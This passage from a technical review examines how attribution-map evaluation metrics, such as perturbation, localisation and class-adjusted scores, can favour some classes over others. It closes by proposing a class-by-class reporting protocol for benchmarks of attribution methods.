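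The results across the grid of constants are consistent with this. For the same network and maps, the lower of the two class means ranged from −0.423 with a constant of −1.5 to 0.056 with a constant of 1. On FordB, it ranged from −0.076 with a constant of −1 to 0.039 with a constant of 0.5. Negative constants generally gave at least one class a negative score, but the best constant varied with the dataset, network and attribution method.

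Baer and colleagues inferred from the scores that the networks associate a specific value with a class, so this is less certain. On FordB with InceptionTime and occlusion maps, the score for class 0 stayed close to zero with every replacement except perhaps some of the constants. It stayed close to zero even with random noise, which has no fixed value for the network to associate with a class. The network may instead default to class 0 when it detects no sign of class 1. Testing it on inputs made entirely of zeros, noise or another replacement would help to show whether this is right.

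These datasets also can't show whether the maps for one class really are worse, because nobody knows which measurements should be important.

### Signals with known features

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), Baer, Grau and colleagues got around this by making signals in which they knew where the distinguishing feature was. They started with 150 steps of random noise and added a raised level, a pulse, a wave or a rising trend at a random place.

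In each dataset, both classes had the same kind of feature. In four datasets, the feature lasted 60 steps in both classes but was twice as strong in class 1. In the other four, it was equally strong in both classes but lasted 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1. The study used the same two network designs and replaced values with zeros or noise. It computed attributions with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. All the networks were at least 90% accurate except one InceptionTime network, which reached 72% on pulses of different strengths.

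A precision-recall score measured how well each map found the feature. At a given cut-off, precision is the share of the highlighted steps that belong to the feature, and recall is the share of the feature that the map highlights. Plotting precision against recall for every cut-off gives a curve, and the area under it, A, is 1 for a perfect map.

For a random map, A is about equal to p, the share of the signal that the feature covers. Long features would therefore score better by chance alone. To correct for this, Baer and colleagues used

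(A − p) / (1 − p),

which is 0 for a random map and 1 for a perfect one. If a feature covers 60 of the 150 steps, p is 0.4, and an area of 0.7 becomes 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. If it covers only 30 steps, p is 0.2, and the same area becomes 0.5/0.8, or 0.625.

On average over the networks and methods, this location score favoured class 1, which had the stronger or longer feature, in seven of the eight datasets. The degradation score favoured class 0 in six. The table shows an example in which the feature was a wave and the maps came from occlusion.

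| Network | Score | Weak wave (class 0) | Strong wave (class 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Location | 0.308 | 0.681 |
| ResNet | Degradation, with zeros | 0.561 | 0.231 |
| ResNet | Degradation, with noise | 0.334 | 0.229 |
| InceptionTime | Location | 0.219 | 0.681 |
| InceptionTime | Degradation, with zeros | 0.417 | 0.428 |
| InceptionTime | Degradation, with noise | 0.261 | 0.434 |

With ResNet, the maps located the strong wave far better than the weak one, but the degradation score was higher for the weak wave. The gap between the classes was much larger when the signals were perturbed with zeros than with noise. Both networks classified at least 99.7% of these signals correctly, so classification errors explain little of these results.

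ResNet's score of 0.561 also shows that replacing a weak wave with zeros made the model lean towards "strong". Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the average probability of "weak" while the most important steps were being replaced was at most 1 − 0.561, or 0.439. With only two classes, the average probability of "strong" was then at least 0.561. ResNet's training data contained no signals without a wave, so the model had not learned how to classify one.

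In the detailed results, most of the contradiction comes from ResNet. When each network's scores are averaged over methods and replacements, ResNet's location score favours class 1 in all eight datasets, although two are almost ties, and its degradation score favours class 0 in all eight. With InceptionTime, the two scores favour the same class in six of the eight. The class a perturbation test favours can therefore depend on the network, even for the same signals.

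Baer and colleagues also checked whether individual signals with higher location scores had higher degradation scores. The average rank correlation for each dataset and class ranged from −0.18 to 0.291. For the waves of different strengths, it was −0.18 for the weak wave and 0.112 for the strong one. Some of these correlations may be low because the maps within a class were all about equally good, which leaves little variation to compare. Even so, the results don't support using the degradation score instead of checking which part of the signal the map highlights.

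### Why the two scores disagree

The location score, which doesn't alter the signal, also differed between classes, so perturbation alone doesn't explain the class differences. Baer and colleagues conclude that attribution methods really perform better on some classes than on others.

That conclusion assumes that a good map should highlight the whole planted feature and nothing else, which is doubtful for the weaker or shorter class. Both classes contain a feature, so a network has to distinguish them by its strength or length. To recognise a short wave, it needs to detect that the wave has stopped, using the noise just outside the feature. To recognise a weak pulse, it may need to rule out a strong pulse anywhere in the signal. A faithful map for class 0 could therefore highlight steps that the location score counts as wrong.

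A network may also rely on only part of a feature. When the feature was a raised level, the maps seem to have highlighted the points where the level changes rather than the whole raised stretch. This lowers the location score even if the network used exactly those points. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that their score may underestimate such maps.

The number of altered steps might also have affected the degradation scores. Baer and colleagues replaced as many steps as the feature contained. In datasets where the features differed in length, they replaced 30 steps for class 0 and 60 for class 1, so the averages cover different shares of the signal. In datasets where the features differed in strength, they replaced 60 steps for both classes, but the degradation score still favoured class 0 in three of those four datasets. The number of steps therefore can't fully explain the difference between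 classes.

The disagreement between the scores is therefore weaker evidence against the perturbation test than it first seems. The location score measures whether a map highlights what the researchers planted, while the degradation score measures how the network responds to altered signals. Both scores can favour some classes, but for different reasons.

### Black, grey and blurred patches in images

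No published study appears to have repeated this comparison on photographs by scoring the same maps with several replacements and reporting results for each class. But several studies show that the replacements commonly used for images can resemble some classes more than others.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs. As they blacked out more patches, a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when they blacked out the least important patches first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to what remained visible.

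Patches in the dataset's average colour or in random colours had similar effects to black ones. Blurring the patches reduced the bias but did not remove it, and people could still roughly recognise pictures that were blurred all over. Blur may also leave more evidence for some classes than for others. For example, a blurred desert keeps its colours and layout, but a blurred bird may lose the markings that identify its species.

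This bias can make a perturbation test useless. Jain and colleagues compared four rankings of patches for the ResNet-50: one made for that network, one made for another copy of it, one made for a different architecture and a random one. Removing the top-ranked patches changed the network's predictions at about the same rate with all four rankings.

Black patches can even make a random ranking look better than a sensible one. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) measured a ResNet-50's average accuracy as they blacked out more and more small squares. It was 0.340 when they first removed the squares that existing saliency maps ranked as most important, but only 0.181 when they removed squares at random. The random order would therefore score better on a test that rewards a fast drop in accuracy. They explain that scattered black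 squares look like a maze or crossword, while the most important squares tend to lie together.

They also developed layer masking, which hides the removed region at every layer so that the network processes only what remains. With this method, as expected, average accuracy was lower when the most important squares were removed (0.484) than when random ones were (0.577).

Their results for individual classes most closely match Baer and colleagues' explanation. They covered the object in each picture with a black or grey mask of the same shape. For comparison, they cut the mask into quarters and rearranged them, which kept its area but destroyed its shape. For sunglasses and obelisks, the network kept more of its accuracy with the intact black or grey mask than with layer masking. A black patch in the shape of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses, and obelisks are often grey.

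Other classes had the opposite problem. When Balasubramanian and Feizi blacked out a prairie grouse, the network often classified it as a black grouse, and it classified blacked-out bee eaters, which are colourful birds, as kites or vultures. In a test that only removes important regions, a map of the sunglasses would seem worse than it is because the replacement preserves some of the evidence, while a map of the grouse would seem better because the replacement adds evidence for a competing class.

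The degradation score might reduce these errors, since black patches in the background could also suggest a black grouse. It would cancel them only if the patches had the same effect in both places, which is unlikely when their shape matters. Balasubramanian and Feizi chose these classes because the differences between masking methods were unusually large, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

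### Newer models

Vision transformers can avoid replacements by leaving some patches out. When Jain and colleagues did this with a small transformer, its predictions stayed spread across the classes, and the test could distinguish the transformer's own maps from random ones. Blacking out patches biased the transformer less than it biased the ResNet-50, but more than leaving them out did.

Blacking out patches of an image can still bias a transformer's predictions. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, tested a transformer trained to detect tumours in brain scans. Blacking out irrelevant parts of a scan could change its prediction from "tumour" to "healthy" while the tumour was still visible. The shift towards "healthy" persisted when they left the central patches intact, which were most likely to contain the tumour.

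To measure such a shift, they compare how often the model predicts each class before and after the alteration:

bias = Σ q ln(q/p),

where p is a class's share of the predictions on unaltered images, q is its share on altered ones, and the sum covers all the classes. If a model calls half of the unaltered scans healthy and 80% of the altered ones, the bias is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. It would be 0 if the shares had not changed.

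This suggests that a perturbation test would score maps for the two classes differently. Black patches would barely lower the model's confidence that a healthy scan is healthy, so even a good map could score about zero, as the maps for class 0 in FordB did. Sridhar and colleagues did not report scores for each class, so this remains a prediction. They reduced the bias by training a simple correction to the model's outputs, without changing the model.

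Leaving patches out of a transformer's input may not solve this part of the problem. If the input leaves out every suspicious area of a scan, the model could still classify the scan as "healthy". A class that a model recognises by the absence of something has no particular region whose removal should lower the score.

The choice of replacement can also determine whether the test detects any difference between maps. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* tested a transformer that classified breast scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The score was the model's average confidence as patches were removed, starting with the most important, so a lower score was better.

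| Replacement | Grad-CAM | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.347 | 0.355 |
| White | 0.332 | 0.409 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.323 | 0.476 |
| Patches left out | 0.336 | 0.512 |

Grad-CAM's score barely changed, but its advantage over a random ranking grew from 0.008 with black patches to 0.176 when the model ignored the patches. The study averaged the scores within each class before combining them but reports only the combined scores, so it doesn't show whether the switch from black patches affected scans with and without lesions differently.

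Researchers still use simple replacements. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) both set removed pixels to zero in one test and start from a blurred image in another. The former then subtracts the first test's result from the second's. Starting from a blurred image avoids large black areas, but it can still give erratic results. In *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) show an aeroplane image whose probability jumped from almost zero to almost one when they restored a few more pixels.

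Akter and colleagues' study of brain scans provides some of the few results for individual image classes. Whether pituitary tumours or gliomas seemed to have the more faithful maps depended on whether the test removed regions or restored them. The network and maps were the same, so the reversal must come from how the tests altered the scans. But the tests differed in more than what they used to replace regions, so repeating a single test with black, grey and blurred patches would show how much of the difference between the tumours comes from the replacement alone.

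## How benchmarks should treat classes

Benchmarks of attribution methods usually publish one average score per method. That average can hide large differences between classes, as in this invented example:

| Method | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Method A has the better mean score, and it is much better for someone who never sees class 3. But B is the better choice for someone who needs maps of that class. Readers can tell this only from the separate scores for each class.

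An average also depends on how many images each class contributes. Baer and colleagues took equal numbers of signals from each class, but 89% of the signals in the full Wafer test set belong to one class. In the Wafer experiment where the two class means were 0.016 and 0.540, an average over the whole test set would be about 0.48 if the common class had the higher mean and 0.07 if it had the lower one. Averaging the two class means gives 0.28 in both cases.

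Image collections can be unbalanced too. Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, evaluated maps on photographs of skin lesions, about 80% of them benign, and reported the results by method. If a method scored 0.5 on benign lesions and 0.1 on malignant ones, it would average 0.42 over such a collection, despite its poor maps for the more dangerous lesions.

### The class-adjusted score

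Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty for differences between classes from the mean:

adjusted score = M − αΔ.

M is the mean score, and α sets the strength of the penalty, from 0 to 1. Δ is half the average gap between two classes:

Δ = Σ |Sᵢ − Sⱼ| / (C(C − 1)),

where Sᵢ and Sⱼ are the mean scores of two classes, C is the number of classes, and the sum counts each pair once. Baer and colleagues used α = 1. They applied the penalty to the degradation score, but the formula works with any measure.

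Method A's three gaps are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, which add up to 1. Dividing by 3 × 2 gives a penalty of 0.17, so A's adjusted score is 0.40 − 0.17, or 0.23. Method B has no gaps and keeps its 0.38, so B now wins. A would still win with any α below 0.12.

With α = 1 and equal weight for each class, the adjusted score is the average, over all pairs of classes, of the lower score in each pair. For A, the lower scores are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.23. With two classes, the adjusted score is the score of the worse class.

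The penalty's maximum depends on the number of classes, so adjusted scores are not comparable between datasets with different numbers of classes. Baer and colleagues intended the penalty to range from 0 to 1, but it can reach 1 only with two classes. Degradation scores run from −1 to 1, so the most unequal result with three classes is two scores of 1 and one of −1. The gaps between pairs of classes are then 0, 2 and 2, and the penalty is 4/6, or 0.67. The maximum is 0.57 with seven classes and about 0.5 with many. Baer and colleagues also warn that averaging over pairs may understate the class differences in ElectricDevices, their only dataset with more than two classes.

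A single bad class barely lowers the average score when there are many others. If one class scores 0 and all the rest score 0.6, the average drops below 0.6 by 0.3 with two classes, 0.09 with seven and 0.0006 with 1,000.

The penalty can also count against a method that accurately shows what a model uses. Suppose a network recognises horses by their shape and boats by the water, and the measure is IoU. A faithful method would score well on horses and badly on boats, which would lower its mean and add a penalty. A method that drew the same blob in the centre of every picture might score about the same on both. The adjusted score could then rank the blobs above the faithful maps.

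A similar problem occurs when the test fails for one class, as it did for class 0 of FordB. The scores of occlusion, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP ranged from 0.15 to 0.19 on class 1, but their adjusted scores for the dataset were nearly identical, at 0.013 to 0.014, because the adjustment discarded the only class on which the test could distinguish the methods.

These objections matter less if researchers use the penalty to diagnose problems instead of to rank methods. Computing it takes no extra runs of the model, and a large value is a reason to look at the scores for each class. Baer and colleagues also recommend this class-by-class analysis. They suggest using the penalty to compare methods as well, but that is harder to defend because the penalty doesn't show whether a gap comes from the model, the method or the test.

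### Gaps that come from sampling noise

Even if a method is equally good on every class, its measured class means will differ by chance. The penalty uses the size of each gap and ignores its direction, so these random differences don't cancel out.

Suppose that scores vary between images with a standard deviation of s, and that each class has n images. The difference between two class means then has a standard deviation of s√(2/n). If the differences follow a normal distribution, their average size is √(2/π) times that, or 2s/√(πn). The penalty is half the average gap, so noise alone produces a penalty of about

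s / √(πn).

The table shows this penalty for s = 0.3, along with the 95% margin of error for a single class mean.

| Images per class | Penalty from noise alone | Margin of error for one class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | ±0.59 |
| 10 | 0.05 | ±0.19 |
| 40 | 0.03 | ±0.09 |
| 300 | 0.01 | ±0.03 |

With one image per class, a perfectly consistent method would get about the same penalty as method A gets for its real differences between classes. Lists of the best and worst classes are even less reliable. If 100 classes were equally easy and each had ten images, the highest and lowest class means would typically differ by nearly 0.5.

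A spread of 0.3 is plausible for many measures. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks in *Does Explainability Transfer?* One of their faithfulness measures alters random groups of pixels and correlates the change in the output with the heat on those pixels. Its scores varied far more between images than between methods. The standard deviation between images was about 0.22 to 0.25, while the averages for all methods and networks lay between −0.07 and 0.09.

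Researchers can check for noise by shuffling the class labels among the images many times and recalculating the penalty each time. If the real penalty is no larger than most of the shuffled ones, there is little evidence that the class matters.

They can also work out in advance how many images they need. With s = 0.3, they need about 140 images per class for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.1 between two classes at the 5% significance level. For a gap of 0.2, they need about 35. These figures apply to two classes chosen beforehand, so a search through many pairs would need more.

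### Correcting for chance

Raw hit rates favour classes with large objects by chance alone. The correction that Baer and colleagues applied to their location score also works here:

(h − p) / (1 − p),

where h is the hit rate for a class and p is the average share of the picture that its objects cover. A negative result means that the method does worse than chance.

Suppose trucks cover 40% of their pictures and have a hit rate of 0.70, while birds cover 5% and have a hit rate of 0.55. The corrected scores are 0.50 for trucks and 0.53 for birds, so birds now rank above trucks.

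Chance matters even more when the reference is a box instead of an outline. In the pictures Nishankar and colleagues used, the box around the object covered 59% of the picture on average. On ResNet-50, eight of the 11 methods they could apply had a hit rate of at least 0.92, which left little room to tell them apart. Grad-CAM had a perfect hit rate on the transformer Swin-B, but only 51% of its heat fell inside the exact outlines. A uniform map would have put 18% there. Boxes particularly favour classes of long objects that often lie diagonally, because much of their boxes is background.

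The IoU expected by chance also depends on object size. If a map highlights a random fifth of the picture, its IoU will be roughly 0.15 for an object that covers 40% of the picture and 0.04 for one that covers 5%.

Random placement can be too easy a baseline, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, as *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* (2020) points out. A benchmark of attribution methods could therefore also score a central blob for each class. If a class's maps barely beat the blob, a high score may reflect how people photograph that class more than how well the method works.

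*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) discusses a test with the same chance level for every class. The test joins four pictures of different classes into a two-by-two grid and measures what share of the positive heat for a class falls in that class's picture. An even map scores 25% whatever the size of the object, and nobody has to outline the objects. *DAVE* (2026) applies the same test to vision transformers.

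The grid creates a different problem for look-alike classes. If it contains two breeds of dog, the network may use features of both dogs as evidence for either breed. Heat on the wrong dog would then accurately show what the network used, but it would lower the score. To prevent this, Rao and colleagues built a version in which each picture has its own final classifier, which the other pictures cannot influence. Any heat outside the right picture is then certainly a mistake. This version requires changing the network, so it tests the method under conditions unlike normal use.

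### What existing benchmarks report

Gevaert and colleagues used 256 correctly classified images from each of their eight datasets. That is about 26 images per class for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but it leaves at least 744 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with no images. They report results by dataset, and their ImageNet sample was too small to provide results by class.

They did test whether each measure ranked the methods in the same order for every image. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the order is always the same and 0 if it is random. Alpha was fairly low for most measures, so the best method often depends on the image. It may also depend on the class, but alpha can't show this because it pools all the images.

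Gevaert and colleagues also compared two related methods, DeepSHAP and the faster DeepLIFT, by counting the images on which each did better. By most measures, DeepSHAP did better on 60% to 80% of the ImageNet images. On MNIST, DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost every measure. Researchers could calculate these percentages for each class too, without running the model again.

Averages also don't show what good and bad maps look like. Papers often illustrate this with a few examples, but the choice of examples can mislead. Rao and colleagues instead sorted all the maps for one grid position by localisation score and divided them into groups from best to worst, with smaller groups at both ends. They then averaged the maps within each group. Most methods behaved consistently over a wide range of images but differed at the extremes.

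Averaging in this way combines all the classes, so the worst group could contain a few pictures from every class or many from only a few classes. Counting the maps from each class in each group would show which. Suppose a benchmark has 100 maps for each of 20 classes. If class made no difference, the worst 5% would contain about five maps from each class, so a class with 40 would stand out. Rao and colleagues made 2,000 maps per method from ImageNet pictures, about two per class, which is too few for such a count.

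Benchmarks from 2026 still mostly average over classes. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) uses 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one from each class, and gives 95% intervals for the averages. This design covers every class equally, so it is suitable for comparing methods overall but not for comparing classes.

Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, compared 15 methods on nine measures. They used one picture per class for ImageNet, ten for each of 102 kinds of flower, and 40 for each of 37 breeds of cat and dog. They compared methods on the same pictures and corrected their significance tests for the number of comparisons, but they averaged the results over each dataset. If the spread in scores between images is about 0.3, 40 pictures per breed are enough for a rough table by breed, which they could make by regrouping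 the scores they already have.

Other studies deal with parts of the problem. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth train the network on pictures with one patch deleted before they test it on such pictures. Because the network has already seen deleted patches, it should be less likely to treat them as evidence of some class. The benchmark ranks methods and networks but not classes. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) reports scores separately for questions that a vision-language model answered correctly and incorrectly. On one set of questions, its method scored 0.603 for correct answers and 0.591 for incorrect ones in a test that restores the most important parts first. Researchers could split scores by class in the same way.

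### A reporting protocol

A benchmark that reports results by class should do the following:

1. **Use several images per class.** With only one, as in the small survey of twenty animals, nobody can tell a hard class from a hard photograph. This need not cost more. A benchmark that can afford 1,000 maps per method could use 50 pictures from each of 20 classes instead of one from each of 1,000. Researchers should choose the classes before they see any results, either at random or to represent properties such as small objects or distinctive backgrounds.

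2. **Publish a table of classes by methods, with intervals.** Readers can then weight the classes to suit their own task, and can see whether a class is hard for every method or only for one. The table should give the number of images per class and state whether each map explains the true class or the predicted one. Otherwise, a low score for "rhinoceros" might come from maps that explain why the network saw a hippopotamus. With hundreds of classes, the full table can go in a data file.

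3. **Fit a model with image and class effects.** A suitable model is score = overall mean + method + class + method-and-class combination + image + error. The class term shows which classes are hard for all methods, and the combination term shows which are unusually hard for a particular one. The image term allows for photographs that are hard for every method. Such a model can also pull noisy class means towards the average. If true class means have a standard deviation of 0.1, images within a class have one of 0.3, and each class has ten images, only about half of a class's distance from the average is likely to be real.

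4. **Control for object size and confidence.** Correcting for chance doesn't remove the disadvantage that a coarse grid has with small objects. Adding size to the model shows whether two classes would still differ if their objects were equally large. Confidence needs more care, because a class may have poor maps precisely because the network is unsure of it, and adjusting for confidence would then hide part of the explanation. The benchmark should therefore give results with and without the adjustment. Using only confident predictions, as Rao and colleagues did with a threshold of 99%, makes the pictures more comparable but may leave few pictures of difficult classes.

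5. **Use more than one measure.** On ResNet-50, Kavak and Wachinger found that guided backpropagation had a hit rate of 0.84, but its maps for the true class and a random other class were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1. A benchmark therefore needs measures of localisation, faithfulness and class sensitivity. Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, likewise found that common tests only partly capture both the stability of a map and its sensitivity to the class. Researchers should also read poor localisation scores alongside faithfulness, because maps that miss the object may be the most revealing ones, as *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) points out.

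Faithfulness tests should also use at least two replacements and report the results for each separately. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages over black, average-colour and blurred replacements, which could hide opposite effects on different classes. Gevaert and colleagues recommend choosing one suitable replacement, because scores with different replacements usually correlate well. On ImageNet, the correlations were 0.75 to 0.87 when they removed the most important pixels first. But scores can correlate well over all images and still shift for a few classes.

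6. **Give the human reference with its own agreement.** People agree much less about where the evidence is in a desert than in a picture of a lighthouse, so the same score can mean different things. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) sets a precedent with maps that predict where people look. It compares scores with a chance map, a centre map and an estimate of the best attainable score, which for one measure was 0.92 instead of the theoretical 1. A benchmark of attribution methods could give the same three reference points for every class.
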